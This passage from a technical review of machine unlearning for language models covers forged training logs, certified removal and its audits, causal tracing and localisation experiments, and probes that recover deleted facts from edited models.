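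The coincidence depends on the data. The records 2, 5 and 6 have a mean of 4.33, and retraining without the 5 gives 4. If a developer reports a mean of 4.33 and claims to have trained on {2, 6}, anyone with those two records can show that the claim is false. Weights can therefore disprove a claim of deletion, but weights that match the claim don't prove it.

A training log can pass verification even when it omits a record that was used in training. Suppose the developer records the weights and the batch of examples at every step, and a verifier recomputes each step. For the loss ½(w − x)², the gradient on one record is w − x, so the average over a batch is w minus the batch's mean. The batches {2, 4, 6} and {2, 6} both have mean 4, so they give the same gradient, w − 4, at any weight. The developer can therefore replace {2, 4, 6} with {2, 6} throughout the log, and every step will still pass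 the check. Thudi and colleagues use the term "forging" for keeping the logged weights and swapping the data.

### How a developer could find a matching batch

Exact ties like this are rare in a real network, but a verifier usually has to tolerate small differences because computers don't always round in the same way. Thudi and colleagues showed that large batches make near-ties likely. Let the updates from single examples have mean μ and total variance σ². Averaging over b examples divides the variance by b, so by Markov's inequality the update g from a random batch satisfies

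P(‖g − μ‖ ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(bt²) = q

If the updates from two batches both lie within t of μ, they are within 2t of each other. With n other batches to choose from, the developer can therefore match one logged step to within 2t with probability at least (1 − q)(1 − qⁿ).

For example, let σ² = 1 and t = 0.1. With batches of 1,000, q is 0.1, and ten candidate batches give a probability of about 0.9. For a log of 100 steps, the bound is this probability to the hundredth power, or about 0.00003. With batches of 100,000, the bound for the whole log is about 0.9. The bound approaches 1 for any tolerance as b grows.

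Thudi and colleagues conclude from this that logs can't define unlearning either. But the theorem only proves that forgeable datasets exist for a developer who can choose the batch size and keep drawing new data. It doesn't show that any particular log is forgeable, and they acknowledge not knowing what the forgeable datasets look like.

They also tried forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a logged step that used the image to be deleted, they drew random batches without that image and kept the one whose update was closest to the logged update. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the resulting weights and the logged ones was about 10⁻⁶. When they restricted the search to 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance stayed below 10⁻⁴.

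### Why forging is harder than it looks

Whether 10⁻⁶ is small enough depends on how close a match is required. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) requires exact equality and gives conditions under which no other batch can produce the same update. If the gradients of all the available examples are linearly independent, two different batches can't have the same average gradient. The paper's test checks a condition of this kind on the lowest-order bits of the gradients. *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (Baluta, 2023) reports that all 55 checkpoints tested, from three small image networks, were unforgeable at 26 bits of precision. The earlier method would have classed such checkpoints as forgeable, because it accepted a near match.

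Baluta also found that differences as small as 10⁻¹⁴ grew during training, and the models visibly diverged within five epochs (passes through the data). So a developer who trained on the forged batches would end up with a different model. A verifier who checks one step at a time would miss this divergence because each check starts again from the logged weights.

*Data Forging Is Harder than You Think* (Suliman, Kadhe and colleagues, 2024) argued that a fair tolerance is the error an honest developer would produce. A fuller paper, *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024), measured that error by training four small models and recomputing their logs. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the honest error was at most about 10⁻⁶, and about 10⁻⁸ for the digit network. The errors in Thudi and colleagues' forgeries were thus roughly a hundred times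 too large to pass as rounding. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error.

Replacing a single example is easier to forge because the rest of the batch stays the same. The forging error was then usually between about ten and nearly 100,000 times the honest error. But in bfloat16, a low-precision number format, it was sometimes no larger than the honest error when one example was replaced in a batch of 100. This exception matters because language model developers often train in bfloat16 with large batches and may be asked to remove a single page. The largest model in these experiments had under six million parameters, so how forging behaves at full scale is an open question.

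Hardware differences also complicate the check. When Suliman and colleagues recomputed an honest log on a different graphics processor from the one that produced it, the error could reach 10⁻⁶, as large as the error from forged logs. A verifier would therefore have to either reject some honest developers or accept some forged logs.

A forger could construct new data instead of searching the existing dataset. Suliman and colleagues proved that this can't give an exact match for a fully connected network that trains on one example at a time. With larger batches, infinitely many exact matches can exist if pixels can take any value. For a batch of 32 digit images and a network with eight hidden units, they found a near-exact match, with an error of about 10⁻⁷. But the altered pixels may not be valid, and they know of no efficient way to find a match made of real images.

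In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) estimate how rare such data are. For smooth losses, they give an upper bound on the volume of data points whose gradient lies within t of a target. The bound shrinks like t^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is the number of directions in which the gradient hardly changes. If d − r is 100, halving t divides the bound by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A forger can search for these points deliberately, but Dixit and colleagues argue that the points would be so unusual that a statistical test on the submitted batches could expose them.

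That argument assumes the data has no exact duplicates, but web text has many. If two newspapers print the same agency story about the novelist and one asks for its copy to be deleted, the other copy is a perfect forgery because it produces the same gradient.

### What is left of the argument

The replies make it less plausible that a developer could forge a detailed log of a small network without leaving signs, but they don't help a verifier who has only the final weights. A forger has to match the logged updates because the verifier checks them. Without a log, the developer can hand over the original model and say that retraining happened to give the same result.

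If the weights still reproduce the deleted page word for word, the novelist has good reason to doubt the claim. But, as Thudi and colleagues concluded, no property of the weights proves that the developer trained the model without the page. This is why other researchers work on replaying logs or on cryptographic proofs, such as *zkUnlearner* (2025), a proof system with defences against forged batches.

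Thudi and colleagues' stronger claim, that approximate unlearning is ill-defined, holds only for definitions that compare one set of parameters with another. Other definitions compare all the parameters an unlearning procedure could produce with all those retraining could produce. Thudi and colleagues accept that these definitions give rigorous guarantees, but point out that someone must still check that the developer ran the procedure.

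### Certified removal

The main definition of this kind, certified removal, comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. As Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) set out in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, an unlearning procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if there is a reference procedure, which sees only the retain set, such that for every forget set and every set S of possible models,

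P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(reference model in S) + δ

P(reference model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearned model in S) + δ

When ε = δ = 0, the two distributions are identical. The reference can be ordinary retraining, but it is often retraining followed by random noise.

The definition limits how well any test can detect that a model once contained the record. Let S be the set of models that a test flags, and let its false positive rate α be the probability that it flags a reference model. By the upper inequality applied to S, the test flags an unlearned model with probability at most e^ε·α + δ. With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false positive rate of 1%, no test can detect more than about 2.7% of unlearned models (2.718 × 1%).

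Applying the lower inequality to the models that the test doesn't flag gives another limit, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − α − δ), which matters when ε is large. Taking the smaller of the two limits with δ = 0 gives:

| ε | Most true cases any test can detect at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

A guarantee with ε = 5 therefore permits almost certain detection. For the guarantee to be meaningful, δ must also be far smaller than 0.01, because a developer who retrains properly 99% of the time and otherwise returns the original model untouched satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

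The guarantee covers records, not facts, so the forty newspaper articles can still teach both models "Porto".

Matching a retrained model may also not be enough when people react to what a published model reveals. Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, showed that retraining from scratch can leak a deleted record if other people's deletion requests depended on the published model. Suppose Ben's record is 3, Cara's is 5 and Anna's is either 2 or 11, and the model is their mean. Ben withdraws only if the published mean is above 5, which happens only if Anna's record is 11. Anna then withdraws in either case. Retraining on the remaining records gives 4 if Anna's record was 2 and 5 if it was 11, so anyone who knows Ben's rule can work out the deleted value.

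### Where the guarantees apply

Many certified methods move the weights close to where retraining would have put them, then add noise to hide the remaining difference. Xue and colleagues describe one such move, the Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss (for many weights, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives). For example, a single weight fitted to the records 2, 5 and 6 by squared error is their mean, 4.33. If record 5 is deleted, the loss on the retained records is ½(w − 2)² + ½(w − 6)². Its gradient, 2w − 8, is 0.67 at the current weight, and its second derivative is 2. Subtracting the step, 0.67/2 = 0.33, moves the weight to exactly 4, the mean of the retained records.

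With a more complex loss, the step misses slightly. If a proof shows that it misses by at most 0.1, the developer can add noise with density proportional to e^(−|z|/0.1) to both the step's result and the reference. Shifting the centre of this distribution by 0.1 changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e, so the result satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 0. More noise would lower ε but make the model less accurate.

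The difficult part is proving how far the unlearned weights can be from the retrained ones. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, it has a single lowest point, and retraining leads there. Regularised linear and logistic regression have strongly convex losses, but neural networks do not. Removing a few examples can send a neural network's training to a distant minimum, so no fixed amount of noise is sure to mask the difference.

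Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful of methods with guarantees for neural networks or other nonconvex models, including two from 2025. Koloskova and co-workers' method, which the audit calls model clipping, keeps the weights inside a ball of fixed radius and adds noise at each step for a set number of steps, then fine-tunes on the retain set without noise. Mu and Klabjan's rewind-to-delete returns to an earlier point in training, continues on the retain set and adds Gaussian noise at the end. Its proof holds only if every step uses the full dataset, which is impractical for a language model. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms for Machine Unlearning* (2026) introduces certified methods that need far less computation because they use small batches.

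The standard language-model methods, such as gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, have no comparable guarantee of how close the resulting model is to a retrained one.

### Testing a guarantee by experiment

Sarmasarkar and colleagues asked whether experiments could detect a false guarantee. They set aside a pool of batches, trained a model on a random half of the pool plus the retain set, and then unlearned that half. An auditor saw only the unlearned model and had to guess which batches from the pool had been used in training. If unlearning worked, the guesses should be right about half the time. A formula converts the number of correct guesses over many runs into a lower bound on ε that holds with 95% confidence.

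The auditor in this test can run the training and unlearning procedures as often as they like, and knows the initial weights and the order of the data. They use repeated runs to learn how a model's confidence differs between batches it has unlearned and batches it has never seen.

The audit used a small image classifier and a character-level model of Shakespeare's plays. For the image classifier, the forget set either was a random sample or came largely from different classes than the retain set.

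| Method | Images, random sample | Images, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Newton-style update with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

Most of the lower bounds on ε in the table are far too high for a meaningful guarantee. The Newton-style update has a proof only for convex losses, and on a neural network it gave the highest bound in the audit. The theorem is still correct, but a developer who cited it for this network would be making a claim that the experiment rules out.

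A low bound is much weaker evidence than a high one. Gradient ascent, which has no guarantee, had a bound of only 0.17 on Shakespeare but about 80 on images. Either it worked better on text, or the auditor's test was worse there.

Model clipping scored about zero in every setting, even when its guarantee was as loose as ε = 100,000. Two of the audit's three authors also helped design that method. The low score does show that this auditor couldn't guess the batches, but the test could never have contradicted most of the guarantees. It used six batches, and there are 20 ways to choose three of them. If the auditor had guessed every batch correctly in all 100 runs, the strongest bound would come from solving

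(eˣ/(eˣ + 19))¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives x ≈ 6.4. The bound on ε is half of this, about 3.2, because the formula compares two unlearned models, each within ε of the same reference. A perfect score could therefore have refuted a claim of ε = 1, but not one of ε = 5.

The formula also assumes δ = 0, whereas both neural-network guarantees allow a small positive δ. A bound above the promised ε would therefore be a warning sign but wouldn't strictly refute the promise.

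To see how much the auditor was missing, Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested it on simple convex problems, where the effect of the noise is easier to calculate. The measurements were closer to the guarantees there, but still below them. In one of two such tests, the better of two auditors gave a lower bound of 1.45 when the guaranteed ε was 5, and 4.43 when it was 20.

These audits test a procedure by running it many times, so they can't show whether a provider used that procedure on the model it delivered. They also take a lot of computation. For model clipping, the auditor trained and unlearned 50 models for each of the 20 possible choices of batches, then another 100 for the test. That is 1,100 runs for one setting, which may be feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

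## Whether locating a fact shows where to erase it

Locate-then-edit methods don't provide a guarantee as certified removal does, but a developer who uses one can claim that specific weights stored "Porto" and that the update rewrote them. If that's right, an auditor knows where to look for anything left over. The claim assumes that researchers can find the weights that store a fact, and that changing those weights erases the fact better than changing others would. Several experiments since 2023 have tested these assumptions, and neither has held up well.

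### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer that ROME edits. Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as it is. The researcher saves every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
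3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but overwrites one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. The model computes the rest as usual.

The score for that hidden state is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

recovery = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

In one published example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring a state raised it to 0.5, the recovery would be 0.499/0.922, or 54%. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which states matter. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same score to models that fill in masked text.

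Meng and colleagues averaged the unnormalised effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. This is why ROME edits an MLP layer in the middle of the model.

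The map shows hidden states, but a developer has to edit weights. A high score means a state carries information about the answer at that point, but the weights that put the information there could be in any earlier layer. The map is also imprecise, because one MLP layer contributes so little that researchers usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers together. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that a model could store any fact equally well in any of the middle MLP layers. If so, tracing might show where a model happens to store a fact but not where an edit would work best.

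### Tracing scores and successful edits

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, then used ROME to replace each one at nine different layers. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best at the layers where that particular fact has a high tracing score. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero.

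They also fitted regressions to measure how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing score alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. A developer who already knows which layer tends to work therefore gains almost nothing from tracing the fact.

The 94.7% figure probably overstates how much the choice of layer matters. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation must come from its failures at the last layer. But the conclusion about tracing also held with paraphrased prompts, another dataset, GPT-2 XL, and fine-tuning in place of ROME.

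Erasing a fact could differ from replacing it, so Hase and colleagues also tried lowering the probability of the true answer without installing a false one. Tracing was no more useful for this. Across five versions of the editing problem and four editing methods, it added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. It helped most when the model had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, a task very similar to the tracing experiment.

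Their suggested explanation is that layers build up information gradually in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing shows where the model carries the fact during a run, which is not necessarily where a developer can most easily change the answer. Overriding is good enough for correcting an outdated fact, but it is a problem for unlearning because an edit that overrides "Porto" from another layer may leave the original in place. Hase and colleagues measured only the answers, so their results don't show how often this happens.

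### Editing where the model looks the fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localisation can work if researchers target the layers where the model looks up a fact. In their account, a model recalls a fact in two stages. Earlier MLP layers look up the subject's attributes and add them to the residual stream. Later attention heads and MLP layers extract the requested attribute and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and similar methods score a component by its effect on the output, which tends to favour the extraction stage. Training only the extraction components blocks one way of getting the fact out, but the fact is still in the residual stream, where a question in another format may reach it.

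The main tests used 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained linear probes to read the athlete's sport at each layer and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B, and 2 to 8 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They then froze the rest of the model and ran ordinary gradient training on the chosen MLP layers.

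In one experiment, the models had to forget that the basketball players play basketball. The table shows the models' accuracy on those players afterwards, first on the prompt format used in training and then on multiple-choice questions with four sports as options.

| Components trained | Training format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching, a faster approximation | 0.0% | 76.7% |
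| Fact-lookup MLP layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| The whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Attribution patching appears to work perfectly in the first column, but the model still picked the right sport on three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup layers carried over to this new format far better, and so did training the whole model without localisation. Both of these models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so training seems to have suppressed the answer "basketball" rather than simply removed the fact. The table is strong evidence against choosing components by their effect on the output, but weaker evidence that finding the lookup stage works better than not localising.

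Editing the lookup layers had a clearer advantage when Guo and colleagues edited models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a new sport. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in these layers gave the new sport more often than models edited with any other localisation, by a margin of over 40%. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten answers came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Here too, training the whole model, all the MLP layers or a random selection was competitive with editing the lookup layers. The same test on CounterFact facts didn't distinguish the methods, because no more than 7% of the answers came back with any of them.

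Guo and colleagues also ran probes on the edited models. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes in early layers could still recover the original sport almost perfectly. The probes were least accurate after edits to the lookup layers. This test is less independent than the others because those layers had been chosen using probes.

### Maps that go out of date

Any localisation describes the model before unlearning starts, and training can move the mechanism it describes. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked this movement in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B by extracting circuits at successive points during fine-tuning. A circuit is a small set of connected components that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. For each connection, they measured how much patching it changed the output, then added up how far these effects had shifted since the start. Circuits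 moved even when the model already answered every training example correctly, and attention components moved much more than MLP components.

The researchers then compared training only the 800 components in the original circuit with training 800 random components that had the same mix of attention and MLP. On arithmetic questions, training the circuit had no substantial advantage. Both approaches did better than training every component, perhaps because there was less to optimise. Chen and colleagues suspect that the original circuit leaves out components that would have become important later in training, and that freezing those components holds the model back. Choosing components from a copy of the model that had already finished training worked better, but a developer would have to complete that training first to know which components to choose.

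Unlearning factual knowledge was a partial exception. On WMDP's biology questions, training the circuit's components left the model wrong 73.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for random components and 68.5% for the whole model. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 45.7%, 44.1% and 46.7%, respectively. The researchers also tried to remove a pattern-completion skill that depends mostly on attention, such as continuing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". For that skill, training the circuit and training random components gave almost the same result, at 95.5% and 95.2%.

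Chen and colleagues call the success of localisation on factual tasks an "illusion of effectiveness", because an earlier localisation still works only if the mechanism happens to move slowly. A developer who wants to erase a person's birth city may not care why it works. But a gain of two percentage points over random components is too small to show that localisation had found where the knowledge was.

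### Forgetting in the right place and the wrong place

None of these experiments could check a localiser against the true location, because nobody knows where a model stores a naturally learned fact. Treating one localiser's choice as the true location is circular, as *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out. A second localiser would score well by agreeing with the first, even if both were wrong. Choosing the location first and then training the fact into it avoids this problem.

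Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, began with existing localisers and then did exactly this. They used TOFU's fictitious authors, with 10% of the 4,000 questions as the forget set, and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Their unit of localisation was the value vector. Three localisers each picked the 10% of value vectors that seemed most relevant to the forget set:

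- Activations favours vectors that the forget set activates strongly, taking their length into account.
- MemFlex favours vectors with a large gradient on the forget set that points in a different direction from the gradient on the retain set.
- WAGLE estimates how much each weight contributes to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for harm to retained knowledge.

Lee and colleagues then ran NPO on those vectors alone, and on a random 10% for comparison.

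Unlearning methods trade forgetting against retention, so comparing them at a single stopping point can be misleading. The researchers blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5% to measure the whole trade-off. The first measure is the area under the curve of retention against forgetting, based on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. The second is TOFU's forget quality when the model has lost 5% of its general usefulness. Higher is better for both. Forget quality is negative here, so values closer to zero are better.

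| Value vectors trained | Area, Llama | Forget quality, Llama | Area, OLMo | Forget quality, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random choice came first in every column, although it only narrowly beat WAGLE on the first measure for Llama. Lee and colleagues had to adapt two of the localisers, because WAGLE normally scores individual weights and MemFlex scores larger modules. The unadapted versions might do better.

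Poor localisers could also explain the result, so the second experiment did not use any. Lee and colleagues first trained all of a model's weights on the retain set alone, which gave them a retrained reference. They then trained that model on the forget set, updating only a random 10% of its value vectors. Finally, they tried to unlearn the forget set twice, once by changing only those vectors and once by changing only a different random 10%.

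They repeated this for two models, both measures and four losses: NPO, RMU, a form of gradient ascent that concentrates on confident predictions, and a preference loss that rewards answers such as "I don't know". The right region did better in nine of the 16 comparisons and the wrong region in seven. All the p-values were above 0.3, so differences this large would often appear even if the region made no difference. With five random seeds, they could have missed a small effect, but the average gap in the area measure was never more than 0.018.

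These losses leave open how the weights should change, so they may have been too indirect. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained each region to reproduce the reference model's MLP outputs layer by layer. The wrong region could do this about as well as the right one.

The made-up memory from the first section, which adds 8 to the score of "Porto", shows how this is possible. A developer could erase it by setting its value vector to zero. Suppose the same question also activates a second memory, with a coefficient of 1. The developer could instead change that memory's value vector so that it contributes −8, which cancels the first memory exactly. Both edits give the same layer output for "Porto", but after the cancelling edit the original memory still contributes its 8 points, so any later training that weakens the second memory lets "Porto" return.

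Lee and colleagues used two measures that both depend on the model's outputs, and they didn't retrain the unlearned models to see what knowledge would return. Their experiment is good evidence that the location makes little difference to how well a model appears to forget, but it doesn't show whether the location affects how easily the knowledge returns.

### Personal data planted in known weights

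LACUNA, from July 2026, does test what comes back after unlearning. Boglioni and colleagues planted 1,200 invented personal profiles in two models, OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters) and OLMo 3 (7 billion). They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group a separate 5% of the eligible weights, scattered at random through the model. When the model trained on a profile, only the weights assigned to that profile's group could change. Ordinary text, mixed in throughout training, could change every weight. Three groups made up the forget set and the other three the retain set.

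The profiles include email addresses, phone numbers, driver's licence numbers and birth cities. For each kind of detail, the benchmark uses 100 profiles to forget and 100 to retain. The details to forget are always of a different kind from those to retain, for example birth cities and licence numbers, because some methods did badly in early trials when both were the same kind. A developer asked to erase one novelist's birth city and keep everyone else's would face the harder case, which the benchmark leaves out.

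Boglioni and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO. They also built an oracle method, OracleGrad, which is given the weights that hold the forget set and runs gradient difference on only those weights. They measured localisation with an AUROC for how well a method's weight changes distinguish the weights in the forget set's mask from all the others. They tried several ways of scoring the changes and kept each method's best result.

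The table gives results for the smaller model. The first four columns of figures show the share of answer tokens that the model still got right.

| Method | Email, forget set | Email, retain set | Birth city, forget set | Birth city, retain set | Localisation AUROC, email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 56.6% | 85.1% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.500 |
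| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 6.8% | 72.7% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.915 |

SimNPO removed most of the email addresses from the model's answers, but its score of 0.515 is barely better than chance. OracleGrad's 0.915 is expected, since the method couldn't change anything outside the mask, but it confirms that the measure can detect precise unlearning.

Scores near 0.5 were also likely for AlphaEdit and MemFlex, because both choose whole matrices or modules to edit, while LACUNA scatters its masks evenly over individual weights. Every module therefore contains about the same share of the target, so choosing one over another can't improve the score. Boglioni and colleagues also checked precision within the chosen modules and found no improvement. The test therefore shows that these methods don't pick out the weights that hold a planted fact, but not whether they would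 find the right module if a fact were concentrated in one.

The birth-city results support Lee and colleagues' conclusion about outputs. MemFlex removed every forgotten city and kept every retained answer, even though its localisation AUROC was 0.501, about chance level. Knowing the true weights helped more with limiting side effects. In the larger model, SimNPO reduced scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never reduced them by more than 1.5.

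### What came back after retraining

To see whether the data could resurface, Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other people's details. For each of the 100 profiles, they then made 200 attempts to extract the forgotten detail and counted the profile as leaked if any attempt succeeded.

For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked the least. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases knowledge instead of hiding it.

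The advantage disappeared for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, where SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did. In the larger model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers, even though its localisation AUROC was 0.500, which is chance level. On licence numbers, SimNPO and OracleGrad leaked the same profiles, which suggests that some profiles are hard to forget whichever weights a method changes. The larger model leaked less than the smaller one for every kind of detail, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten more or their attack was too weak for a model of that size.

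Even the email result doesn't isolate the effect of location. OracleGrad and SimNPO use different losses, and OracleGrad changes far fewer weights. Either difference could affect what comes back. The experiment doesn't include gradient difference confined to an equally large set of wrong weights, which is the central comparison in Lee and colleagues' study.

### How the two studies fit together

Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't require a particular set of parameters, while Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. Both conclusions can be right because of differences between the two studies.

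| | Lee and colleagues | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of localisation | Whole value vectors in MLP layers | Individual weights in attention and MLP layers |
| Share holding the forget set | 10% of value vectors | 15% of eligible weights |
| Retain data during unlearning | Not used | Used |
| Compared with the true location | The same loss in a wrong location | Other unlearning methods |
| Outcome | Trade-off between forgetting and retention | The same kind of trade-off, plus leakage after retraining |

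The answer seems to depend most on which outcome is measured. In the example of the two memories, cancelling "Porto" and erasing it score the same on Lee and colleagues' measures, but only the cancelled memory could return in a retraining test.

Whether a method trains on retain data also matters. Lee and colleagues left this data out because a developer may not have it, and because in their trials it favoured retention at the expense of forgetting. A method that also trains on the retain set can repair damage wherever it occurs. This may be why MemFlex kept nearly all the retained answers in LACUNA even though it changed the wrong weights.

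A direct test would combine the two designs by planting a fact, unlearning it with the same loss in the right weights and in the wrong ones, and retraining both models to see which recovers the fact sooner. The closest existing evidence is Guo and colleagues' retraining test on athletes, where random components did about as well as the lookup layers. That counts somewhat against the idea that location matters, but Guo and colleagues didn't know the true location either. For now, the claim that erasing in the right place prevents recovery rests mainly on LACUNA's results for email addresses.

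### Planted and natural knowledge

How far either study applies to ordinary models depends on whether planted knowledge resembles knowledge from ordinary training, in which every document can change every weight. Lee and colleagues trained only 10% of the value vectors on the forget set and froze all the other weights. They chose 10% partly because the model then learned about as well as it did with full training, but they say it's unclear whether their findings carry over to models trained in the usual way. LACUNA is somewhat closer to ordinary training, since its model was also trained on general text while it learned the profiles.

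Some of LACUNA's side experiments suggest that natural facts are less confined. The models memorised clearly less with masks than without them, and with masks of 1% or 2% they couldn't memorise the profiles to a usable degree. A model that can use all its weights probably spreads a fact over more of them than a 5% mask allows.

The researchers also tried masks made of whole attention heads and MLP neurons, and the models learned about equally well. So a model doesn't seem to need to store a fact in any particular kind of place. Where it stores a fact during ordinary training may depend partly on chance. That would fit what Hase and colleagues saw in GPT-J, where many facts had their strongest traces well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit.

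Even for planted facts, the "true location" is only the mask, the set of weights that the researchers allowed to change when they planted the fact. To answer a question about a birth city, the model also has to recognise the name and retrieve the answer, and much of that happens in weights outside the mask. Changing those weights can prevent the model from retrieving the fact, even if the weights inside the mask stay the same.

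LACUNA also keeps the forget and retain sets in separate weights, which should make precise erasure easier. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested how much such separation helps in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small models on Wikipedia, using a technique from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that confines a topic's updates to chosen weights. They varied the share of training steps that used the technique, from none to all, which made biology more or less distinct from other subjects in the models' hidden states. They then ran three ordinary unlearning methods that used no information about how the models had been trained.

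For the same amount of forgetting, the models that kept biology most separate lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the most mixed model did, both with RMU and with a weighted form of gradient ascent. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values while training on retained text, the most mixed model lost only about 1.3 times as much as the most separate ones, and the error bars overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training technique may also have changed other things about the models. But the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

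The model that stores the novelist's birth city was not trained this way. The fact probably shares weights with other people's birth cities and with other facts about Porto, and no one has a true mask for it. OracleGrad's results are therefore a better guide to what a developer could achieve with perfect information than to what a localiser can achieve today.

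## What dissection finds inside an unlearned model

A model that no longer gives "Porto" as the novelist's birth city may still compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it in layers near the end. Researchers look for this remaining information by reading hidden states and weights, or by changing part of the model or its input to see whether the answer returns. They need such changes to show that the answer depends on the information, because reading can show only that the information is present.

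### Deleted facts in the middle layers of edited models

Hase and colleagues had suggested that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) later looked for the overridden facts. They used ROME to make GPT-J answer "dummy" in place of a fact it knew, editing one fact at a time. They then applied the logit lens at several layers and collected up to 20 candidate answers from the words that ranked near the top at some layer or whose probability rose or fell most from one layer to the next.

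The deleted answer was among the candidates for 38% of the CounterFact facts. With MEMIT the rate was 73%, and it reached 89% on a second set of questions. Some of these hits could be luck, since 20 guesses at a country will often include the right one. But a single guess still recovered 18% of the facts deleted with ROME, which is harder to explain by luck. The test covered only one-token answers and used a model that is now old.

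Patil and colleagues also tried a defence, changing the edit's objective to make the logit lens readings at the middle layers as uninformative as possible. For ROME, this reduced the logit lens attack's success rate from 38% to 2.4%. But an attack that only rephrased the question still worked 28% of the time, compared with 29% before the defence. The defence seems to have hidden the facts from the logit lens without removing them.

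### Restoring the original parts

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) intervened on models unlearned by gradient training, whereas the logit lens only reads a model's internals. Such training could suppress a fact by changing the MLP layers' value vectors, their coefficients or what the attention layers pass along. The researchers restored each of these to its original state in turn and measured how much of the original behaviour returned.

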